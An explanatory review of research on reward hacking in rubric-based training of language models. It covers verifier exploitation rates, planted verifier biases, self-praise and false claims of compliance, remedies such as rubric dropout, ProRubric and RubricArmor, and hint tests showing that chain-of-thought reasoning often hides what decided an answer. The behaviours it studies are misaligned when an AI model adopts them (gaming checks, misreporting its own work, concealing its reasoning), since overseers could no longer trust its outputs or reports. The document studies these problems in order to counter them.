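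In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on medical and science questions, using rubrics of 7 to 20 items to score its answers. Their best method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training on a judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave both the training rewards and the HealthBench scores, so the trained model may partly have learned what that judge rates highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, doesn't have this problem, but it was only 7%.

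In the best method, the verifier read the rubric and gave a single mark, somewhat like the examiners' global ratings of clinicians, rather than adding up separate items. Writing a rubric for each question worked better than using a fixed list of generic criteria.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model to write research plans. Human experts preferred its plans to the original model's in 70.0% of their judgments. They also judged that its plans met 79.8% of the rubric items, compared with 73.8% for the original model's plans, but they gave credit even when a plan addressed an item imperfectly. Their overall preference is better evidence of substance than the share of items met, though it may not have been fully independent of the rubric.

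### A weak verifier and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of a rising reward reflects better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject they trained the model twice, changing only the verifier. One run used GPT-4o-mini, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger OpenAI model that costs substantially more to run.

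A reference panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on the training. An item counted towards the panel's score only if all three models marked it as met.

The researchers checked the panel and the two verifiers against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 items in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to items the experts passed and items they failed. The panel members and the strong verifier all scored between 79 and 82. The weak verifier was only a few points behind, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. But the experts had marked answers by older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained against these verifiers.

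Training demands much more of a verifier than such a test does. In each medical run, the verifier scored roughly a million responses (16 per question in each of five passes over 12,519 questions). Even an occasional kind of mistake will occur thousands of times, and each time training rewards whatever in the response caused it.

To see whether this happened, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts on 300 test questions after every 25 training steps. They called an item newly credited if the verifier ticked it now but had not ticked it 25 steps earlier. A new tick was incorrect if all three panel members rejected it. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new ticks that were incorrect:

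ExploitationRate(t) = Σ w N(t) J(t) / Σ w N(t)

The sums run over all items and questions. N(t) is 1 if an item is newly credited, J(t) is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and both are 0 otherwise. If ten equally weighted items are newly credited and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%. A fifth item that only two members reject does not count, so the measure is cautious unless all three make the same mistake.

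| | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Incorrect share of new ticks, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Incorrect share of new ticks, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rise under the weak verifier is better evidence of exploitation than the starting level. Before training, 10.3% of all its verdicts in medicine were wrong ticks. Most verdicts at that stage were not ticks, so the share of ticks that were wrong would have been well above 10% even without exploitation. The later rise could also partly reflect a shortage of real improvements, since the share of wrong ticks goes up when correct new ticks become rarer.

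Other measurements make the rise hard to dismiss. The weak verifier's reward kept climbing to the end of training, but the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 around the middle of training and then slipped to 0.36. HealthBench scores followed the same pattern under the weak verifier. They rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (Mahmoud and colleagues say a quarter). Under the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

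Larger models had the same problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-verifier medical run with models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the panel gave them better scores, but in both cases the exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Even 32 billion parameters is small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to the largest commercial models. The researchers could also afford only one run of each kind, so they can't say how much the results would vary with a different random start.

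They looked for a warning sign that would not require three expensive judges. Their method has the model write responses with the rubric in view, then compares how likely the model is to write those responses with and without the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. The weak verifier's reward could not be used this way because it peaked at or near the end of training.

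In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on the medical questions when it could read the rubric. This was about twice the highest score that training with the weak verifier achieved without the rubric. The model could already meet most of the criteria once it knew them. Much of what it has to learn from training is therefore which criteria the rubrics tend to include.

### Three kinds of wrong tick

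Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 incorrect new ticks from the four runs and sorted them by the type of mistake the verifier made. The shares below are theirs, and the examples use the earlier case of the patient with the blood pressure tablets.

| Mistake | Item | What the response contains | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | Names paracetamol and gives the maximum daily dose | Names paracetamol | 36.0% |
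| Filling in something unstated | Explains why the patient should avoid ibuprofen | Tells the patient to avoid ibuprofen | 34.6% |
| Matching too loosely | Says that ibuprofen can make the tablets less effective | Says that painkillers can affect other medicines | 29.4% |

A busy human marker could easily make any of these mistakes. They all favour responses that mention many topics briefly, because a passing mention is often enough for a tick. A model that learns to mention everything will therefore gain more from a lenient verifier than a model that explains a single point properly.

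The weak verifier made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were similar and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these weaknesses are common to rubric marking in general rather than particular to one model. They may be right, but GPT-5.4 described every mistake and a smaller version of it sorted them, so some of the similarity could come from the way these models describe things.

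*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a more extreme mistake, which it calls vacuous credit, where the verifier gives a high mark for information that is completely absent from the response. When another small model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on HealthBench with either GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier, its training reward rose while its score from a panel of stronger judges fell. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' finding with a different model and a more recent verifier.

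### When the rubric leaves out the faults

A strong verifier greatly reduced the wrong ticks but did not ensure better answers. In the medical run with the strong verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

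The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the changes when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
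| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. A patient who asks about ibuprofen would have to read nearly three times as much text, and more of it would be wrong or irrelevant.

The rubrics are a likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items. Presence-based items, such as stating a fact or adding a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, compared with 8.6% for absence-based items, such as making no false statements. During training, the share of presence-based items that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add the same sentence about consulting a doctor to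 almost any medical answer.

Writing a balanced rubric is hard because nobody can list every false or irrelevant thing that a model might add, even if a doctor can specify the facts that a good answer should mention. General items such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" cover many of these additions, but are much harder to verify than specific ones.

The evidence that presence-based items caused the decline is only correlational. When the researchers followed individual questions through training, answers that met more presence-based items were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20). But the share of claims that were incorrect was practically unrelated to the number of such items met. The trained model may therefore have made more mistakes because it made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be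 wrong.

This matters for interpreting the fall in factual correctness, because the judges' scale counted errors. An answer with one or two wrong claims was supposed to get a 5, and one with three or four a 3. If 5% of a model's claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error on average and an answer with 60 contains three. The longer answer would then get a 3 instead of a 5, even though its claims are just as reliable. The extra errors still matter, because a patient who believes every claim would believe three false ones instead of one.

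The comparison without the rubric was not entirely neutral either. The judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Many doctors would agree with that rule, but it favours the untrained model, and different instructions might have produced a smaller majority than 78.4%. No doctors compared the two sets of answers.

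On HealthBench questions, the disagreement was much milder. When judging without the rubric, a majority of the panel preferred the untrained model on 407 of 718 questions (57%), excluding ties. The answers also grew less, to 1.7 times their original length. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to absence-based items, but the model had not trained on them, so this better balance can't explain the milder result.

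A stronger verifier reduced the decline in quality but did not eliminate it. According to GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the science run with the strong verifier, which came closest to a draw, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons. The remaining decline resembles the result for experienced doctors, who lost checklist points by skipping questions they did not need. The rubric gives credit for coverage, so a good short answer earns fewer points because it covers less.

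To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to change the rubrics, for example by giving absence-based items more weight, and train again. Mahmoud and colleagues leave this to later work. Others have since tried to repair rubrics or randomly drop some of their items during training.

### Training with a known fault in the verifier

All of these findings rest on one set of models judging another, and the panel may make some of the same mistakes as the verifiers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks for which a program can determine the correct verdict. The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model on rewards from deliberately weakened verifiers, while an exact verifier separately scored every response. In every replication, training on an overgenerous verifier produced a lower true score than training on the exact one, and the difference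 was statistically significant in most of them. A second overgenerous verifier lowered the true score even more. Chance is a less likely explanation for these replicated results than for Mahmoud and colleagues' single runs.

Few medical or writing tasks have an exact verifier. For these, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL, which starts with an ordinary verifier and adds a fault that the researchers choose. The reward is

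J_biased = J_unbiased + α · b

J_unbiased is the ordinary rubric score. A second judge checks for one irrelevant feature and sets b to 1 if the response contains it and 0 if not. In the main experiments, α was 0.5, so the feature was worth half as much as a perfect rubric score. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the model starts optimizing for the bonus.

The researchers planted four preferences, one at a time: for certain words, for a particular three-part format, for a warm closing phrase, and for self-praise in the response. They trained Qwen3-4B with each preference on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench, for eight runs in all.

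In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the planted preference. The table shows the step at which this began, defined as when the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had become common in the highest-scoring responses. The last column is the model's score on a related benchmark after training (IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench for the others).

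| Training tasks | Planted preference | Exploitation began | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 36.1 |

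Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. All three planted preferences in the VerInstruct runs therefore left it worse at following instructions than before training. In the medical runs, only self-praise left the model below its starting score, while the other two preferences removed most of the gain from training. The damage did not always show on other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares whole answers, some of the affected models matched or beat the one trained without a planted preference.

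Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in when exploitation began to the model's earlier behavior. They looked at the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and compared how often each feature appeared in good and poor responses. Self-praise was more common in poor responses (the odds ratios were 0.53 and 0.57), and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it. The other features appeared about as often in good responses as in poor ones, with odds ratios from 0.86 to 1.09, and the model was exploiting all of them by step 301. Training that reinforces good responses also reinforces the features that tend to accompany them, which gives those features a head start. Six runs are too few to establish this as a general rule, but it is plausible, and it is worrying because human readers are unlikely to be suspicious of a feature that often accompanies good work.

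The model never exploited the warm closing on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that it rarely produced these features to begin with, so the bonus had nothing to reinforce. The difficulty of producing a feature also seems to matter. When asked to use the required format, the model succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly once the model began exploiting it.

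A real verifier is unlikely to give half a perfect score for a single word, so the speed of these runs is weak evidence about ordinary training. A smaller bonus delayed the exploitation of certain words on HealthBench, from step 91 to step 133 when α was 0.3, but did not prevent it. The ordinary verifier in CHERRL may also have unknown faults. Two of the researchers marked responses from 24 points in training by hand, and their scores differed from the verifier's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This agreement is reasonable, but the check was small and the markers knew the purpose of the study.

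Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to estimate from the training records when exploitation began, without seeing the ordinary score or knowing the planted preference. It compared early and late responses and found the exploitation in all six runs, with estimates off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined 16 moments in training one at a time, missed three of the six. A friendly closing does not look suspicious in a single response, only when nearly every response has one.

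Models also learn to praise their own work when nobody has planted a preference for it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compares models trained with different rubric-based rewards on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with precise instructions. Before training, the model ended 10 responses with a summary or an assessment of its own work, and one of these claimed that the response had followed the instructions. After training with a reward called Rubric-ARM, it ended 133 this way, and 56 of those claimed compliance.

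These additions often broke the instructions the model claimed to have followed. If a prompt asks for an answer entirely in capitals, a closing sentence in ordinary type makes the response fail. The model failed 63% of the instructions about capitalisation. Accuracy rose by 12 points when the scoring also accepted responses that passed without their first line, last line or markdown emphasis (such as bold type). The models trained with the other rewards rarely assessed themselves, so training with rubrics does not inevitably produce this habit.

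## Attempts to stop models from exploiting checklists

A remedy for a verifier's wrong ticks may do nothing about faults that the rubric leaves out. Researchers can use a stronger judge with the same rubric to check whether wrong ticks have become rarer, but that judge will probably overlook the omitted faults. To test whether the remedy helps with those, they need judges who don't use the rubric.

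Most of the remedies below date from August to October 2026, which has left little time for anyone to replicate them.

### Changing which items count

A rubric that stays the same throughout training gives the model a fixed target. A model that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy the item "well-organized" regardless of what the rest of the answer contains. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore removed a random share of the items from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. They scored all 16 responses to a question on the same remaining items so that the responses could still be compared fairly.

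Two judges scored answers during each training run. The proxy judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training reward. The gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is a stronger model from another company. It costs at least 20 times as much to run, so it scored answers only every 20 steps. The proxy-gold gap is the proxy judge's score minus the gold judge's. The overclaim fraction is the share of all items that the proxy judge ticks and the gold judge rejects. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted items, and the proxy judge ticks 14. The gold judge accepts eight of those and one that the proxy judge missed. The overclaim fraction is 6/20, or 30%, and the gap is 14/20 minus 9/20, or 25 percentage points.

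The change in the gap between proxy and gold scores during training matters more than its size, because a lenient proxy judge would produce a gap even if the model had learned no tricks. In the medical run without dropout, the gold score of an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The table compares this run and its science counterpart with runs that dropped about half the items.

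| | No dropout | About half the items dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: best gold score | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Medicine: average gold score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine: overclaim fraction, same steps | 40.4 | 37.2 |
| Science: best gold score | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Science: average gold score, steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Science: overclaim fraction, same steps | 37.3 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Without dropout, a developer who stopped the science run at its peak would have had a model scoring 67.5, about ten points above the average late in training with dropout. Dropout therefore mostly helps developers who train for too long.

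Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once. They repeated one with a 4-billion-parameter model, where dropping half the items had raised the late medical score from 23.2 to 26.2, the largest medical gain in the study. The second run scored 23.1, so the gain disappeared. The science gains for the 8-billion-parameter model are larger and harder to attribute to chance, but nobody has repeated those runs.

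It is also unclear why dropout works. Let w_k be the weight of item k, and δ_k the difference between a response's verdict on that item (1 or 0) and the average verdict for its group. The response's lead over the group is u = Σ w_k δ_k. If each item drops out with probability f, then

average lead = (1 − f) u, variance of the lead = f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_k²

The factor 1 − f applies to every response, so it disappears when the program standardises the scores. On average, a shortcut therefore remains as rewarding as before, relative to honest improvement. Dropout changes only the noise, which is greater when a lead depends on fewer items. For example, if one response leads by 4 points on a single item and another leads by 1 point on each of four items, both leads average 2 points with f = 0.5, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The noisier reward may slow the learning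 of tricks that depend on one item, though Yang and colleagues offer this only as intuition. Unlike the random back-checks of auditors in Gujarat, dropout does not detect cheating, and a shortcut at worst earns no reward.

Near-duplicate items weaken ordinary dropout, which removes half the items at random. If two items state the same requirement, both are removed only about a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so the shared requirement disappears about half the time. It scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gap is relative to a repeat run of ordinary dropout that scored lower than the first. The first run scored 26.2, higher than both corresponding block runs.

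The gold judge used the benchmarks' own rubrics, which share no items with the training rubrics. This is a harder test than reusing the training rubrics, and it could reveal some omissions. However, no judge compared whole answers without a rubric. Randomly removing items also cannot supply a missing one, such as an item that checks for false claims.

### Changing how the items combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easier points. Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever. A short answer tells them to get the baby seen by a doctor now and explains why, while a long answer covers nearly everything except that instruction.

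| Group | Item | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby now | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Urgency | Explains that fever at this age can mean a serious infection | 2 | Met | Met |
| Urgency | Lists signs that call for an ambulance | 1 | Met | Met |
| Home care | Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 2 | Not met | Met |
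| Home care | Advises the parent to keep feeding the baby | 2 | Not met | Met |

The weighted sum gives the short answer 6/10 and the long one 7/10, so training favours the answer that could leave a sick baby at home. A joint rule gives credit for a group of items only if the answer meets all of them. The short answer still scores 6/10, but the long one gets no credit for urgency and falls to 4/10.

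The paper's method, ProRubric, uses a joint rule of this kind. Before training, a language model sorts the 20 to 30 items of each rubric into two to five groups. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names something that makes the answer fail the group whatever else it contains. The reward is

R = Σ_k W_k Π_{i in k} q_i / Σ_k W_k

Here W_k is the total weight of group k. The value q_i is 1 if the answer meets item i (or avoids it, if the item describes a fault) and 0 otherwise, so one failure makes its group's product zero. In practice, the verifier reads the description and gives one yes-or-no verdict for the group.

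The failure clause covers cases that the joint rule misses. An answer with two pages of home remedies and "see a doctor now" in its last line meets all five items in the example and scores 10/10 under either rule. A clause that fails an answer on urgency for burying the instruction would cut the score to 4/10.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and scored it in two ways. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria that doctors agreed on and that the training did not use, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers. Results for trained models are averages over three runs.

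| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same items, joint rule | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same items, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum plus an item on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
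| ProRubric plus the same item | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Applying the joint rule to the original wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that how items are combined matters. It is weaker evidence for ProRubric, because a verifier that read the whole list and gave one mark did just as well without grouping or failure clauses. Gunjal and colleagues had also got their best results from a single mark.

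Another result fits the explanation poorly. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points and left the joint reward almost unchanged, as expected. But deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points under the weighted sum, 0.8 under the joint rule and 2.2 under ProRubric, although a joint rule is supposed to penalize such an omission heavily. Perhaps many of these answers had already failed the group containing the advice, so deleting it could not lower their score for that group any further.

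In theory, better weights might achieve the same thing as a joint rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that weighted sums can induce any division of effort that other monotone rules can, although their theorem does not strictly cover ticks. The researchers tripled the weight of critical items and gave duplicates no weight, but appropriateness stayed at 25.3. They tried only this one set of weights, so better ones may exist.

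Adding the missing item helped almost as much as changing the rule. Under the weighted sum, an item asking for an answer that addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, compared with 10.8 for ProRubric. The researchers do not count the item as part of their method because it is close to what the test measures. Still, combining it with ProRubric gave a better result than ProRubric alone, which suggests that incomplete rubrics are part of the problem.

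Judges who saw no rubric also compared ProRubric's answers with the untrained model's on 100 medical questions for each of three runs. The table shows the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Judge | After training on the weighted sum | After training with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 94% | 80% |

ProRubric did better with both judges, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated it above no training. That model had also written ProRubric's groups and failure clauses, so its rating deserves less weight. GPT-5.6-luna rated the medical answers worse after training with ProRubric than before.

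Credit still adds up across groups, so the model can score higher by saying more, and its answers remained over three times their original length. The researchers avoided the loss of appropriateness by fine-tuning the same model to imitate answers that had already scored well on rubrics. This version scored 66.3 for appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. But its accuracy on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, fell by 5.7 points, while accuracy barely changed with ProRubric.

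### Changing the items

The training program only compares the 16 responses to a question with each other, so an item that all of them meet has no effect on training. As the model improves, this happens to more of the easy items. In *Chasing the Tail* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues keep the comparison useful by refining rubrics to separate excellent answers from merely good ones. The refined rubrics may still not rule out new exploits.

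Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for exploits before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, works like this:

1. A language model writes a rubric for the question.
2. An attacker, also a language model, writes a bad answer meant to meet every item.
3. The verifier checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge checks that its defect is real and serious.
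4. Another model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other valid items have survived.
5. The attacker tries again, for up to seven rounds or until three in a row bring no accepted revision.

In the paper's simplest example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location. An answer with a false population could still pass. The loop closes only the gaps that the attacker finds, and a model in training makes far more than seven attempts.

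Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. On average, the original rubrics favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time, those from *Chasing the Tail* 74.0%, and RubricArmor's 77.1%. Much of RubricArmor's gain depended on having the attacker write an actual bad answer, since the average was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects. The test can expose items missing from a rubric, because the preferred answer does not depend on the rubric. But the answers come from existing collections, so none of them results from training against these rubrics.

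The researchers also trained three models on each kind of rubric. GPT-4.1 then compared whole answers from the AlpacaEval benchmark without using the training rubrics. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model show why answer length matters.

| Rubrics used in training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.7 | 28.9 |
| Written directly by a language model | 32.9 | 30.2 |
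| *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0 | 31.9 |
| RubricArmor | 39.6 | 33.6 |

Rubrics from *Chasing the Tail* raised the ordinary win rate by 12.3 points but the length-adjusted rate by only 3.0. Much of the apparent improvement therefore probably came from longer answers. RubricArmor had the best length-adjusted rate for all three models. This is the right kind of test for incomplete rubrics, but it doesn't show that RubricArmor prevented exploitation. Even the directly written rubrics improved the model, and the researchers report no run in which those rubrics made answers worse but the repaired ones did not. They call the evidence on reward hacking indirect.

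*MetaRubric* revises checklist items during training, using the model's own answers, to reduce vacuous credit, the ticks a verifier gives for absent content. In a test on 1,000 responses that had earned a tick, GPT-5.5 deleted everything that met the item. GPT-4o-mini still ticked the item in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content therefore made surprisingly little difference to either verifier.

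MetaRubric has the verifier give each item three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The item earns the lowest of the three. An answer that states the wrong sample size contains the required kind of information but does not satisfy the item, so it earns little. The total then faces two further checks:

R = min(rubric score, S) × (1 + Q) / 2

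S measures how well the evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole, and Q is the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision. If the rubric score is 0.9, S is 0.5 and Q is 0.6, the reward is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. These checks apply to the whole answer, so they can penalise false or irrelevant additions that no rubric item mentions, provided the verifier notices them.

After each stage of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to the kinds of items that the model often fails, and a language model proposes clearer wording. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". MetaRubric keeps the new wording only if it preserves the original requirement and brings the verdicts on other answers closer to a reference panel's. Revision can therefore clarify existing items but not add missing ones.

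The main test without a rubric is PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers of yes, no or maybe. Compared with ordinary training on a fixed rubric, MetaRubric raised accuracy by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points for three models. Other training algorithms produced most of this gain without MetaRubric's changes, and MetaRubric beat the best of them by 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. With one run per setting, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The test also provides little evidence about incomplete rubrics, because the training rubrics already had an item for giving the correct answer.

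The revised rubrics do not seem to be better than the originals when used on their own. A fresh model trained only on the final version scored 9.04 on the accuracy part of the harder HealthBench questions, compared with 8.83 for the untrained model, 10.56 for ordinary training on the original rubric, and 13.02 for the full method. The researchers suggest that the sequence of revisions matters, since each one addresses what the model is getting wrong at the time. If so, a developer could not reuse the finished rubric and would have to repeat the whole process for each new model.

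### Knowing when to stop

The ordinary runs in *Rubric Dropout* produced good models before bad ones, so a developer could save copies during training and keep the best. It is difficult to find the best copy without paying for a gold judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign, the self-internalization gap, that can be calculated from the model's own probabilities alone.

They compute it at each checkpoint from ten answers to each of 300 questions, all written with the rubric in view:

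Δ = average of (ℓ_prompt − ℓ_cond)

Here ℓ_prompt is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) when the model is given only the question, and ℓ_cond is the average when it is also given the rubric. Δ is normally negative. At Δ = −0.3, a typical token is about 0.74 times as likely without the rubric as with it, since e^−0.3 is about 0.74. At −0.1, the ratio is about 0.90, and it approaches 1 as Δ approaches zero.

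Across the four training runs, Δ correlated strongly (0.91 to 0.97) with the score from the panel of three stronger judges. Under the weak verifier, Δ peaked midway through training and then levelled off or reversed. The method needs no outside judge, but a developer can recognise a peak only after passing it. Four runs with one family of models are also limited evidence for a general rule.

The panel used the same rubric as the training, so these correlations don't cover faults that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, Δ kept improving to the end, even though judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. A developer relying on Δ would have continued training. The developer could catch this problem by having such judges compare about a hundred answers from each checkpoint with the untrained model's, but that requires the outside judge the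 method was meant to avoid.

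## Whether a model's stated method is the method it used

An evaluator can ask a model to show its reasoning as well as its answer. The model's stated method is usually its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. If that text leaves out whatever determined the answer, the model still gets a tick for a rubric item such as "explains its reasoning", even though its account is misleading.

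A researcher can check a model's account of its method by asking the same question twice and changing one thing the second time. Nobody could rerun the Chinese drug trials to check whether their authors had described them truthfully.

### Planting a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with introducing this approach. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. The test now usually goes like this:

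1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and picks, say, C.
2. The researcher asks again and adds a hint, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B", where B is wrong.
3. If the model switches to B, the researcher assumes that the hint caused the switch. Other runs don't count.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

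The disclosure rate is the share of switches to the hinted option where the model mentions the hint in its reasoning. Some switches happen by chance, because a model may answer differently when asked again. If 20% of answers move to the hinted option and 2% would have moved there anyway, a tenth of the switches have nothing to do with the hint, and an accurate explanation of them would not mention it.

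*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, corrected for such coincidences. It tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. By Young's account, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. These rates are low, although *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do.

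The Anthropic researchers also found that further training that rewarded correct answers raised disclosure modestly before the improvement levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its output disclosed this less than 2% of the time. This is unsurprising, since a reward that depends only on the answer does not reinforce disclosing where the answer came from.

### Replications in 2026

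Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and was only weakly related to model size.

Young scored every case in two ways. In the stricter test, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and passed only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

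| Hint | Disclosed, according to Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The marking program's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Whether a model counts as having disclosed a hint depends heavily on the test. If its reasoning mentions the professor's opinion but then argues for B on other grounds, it has disclosed the hint without disclosing that the hint decided its answer. The phrase search still counts this as disclosure, much as a checklist gives a tick for the word "randomised".

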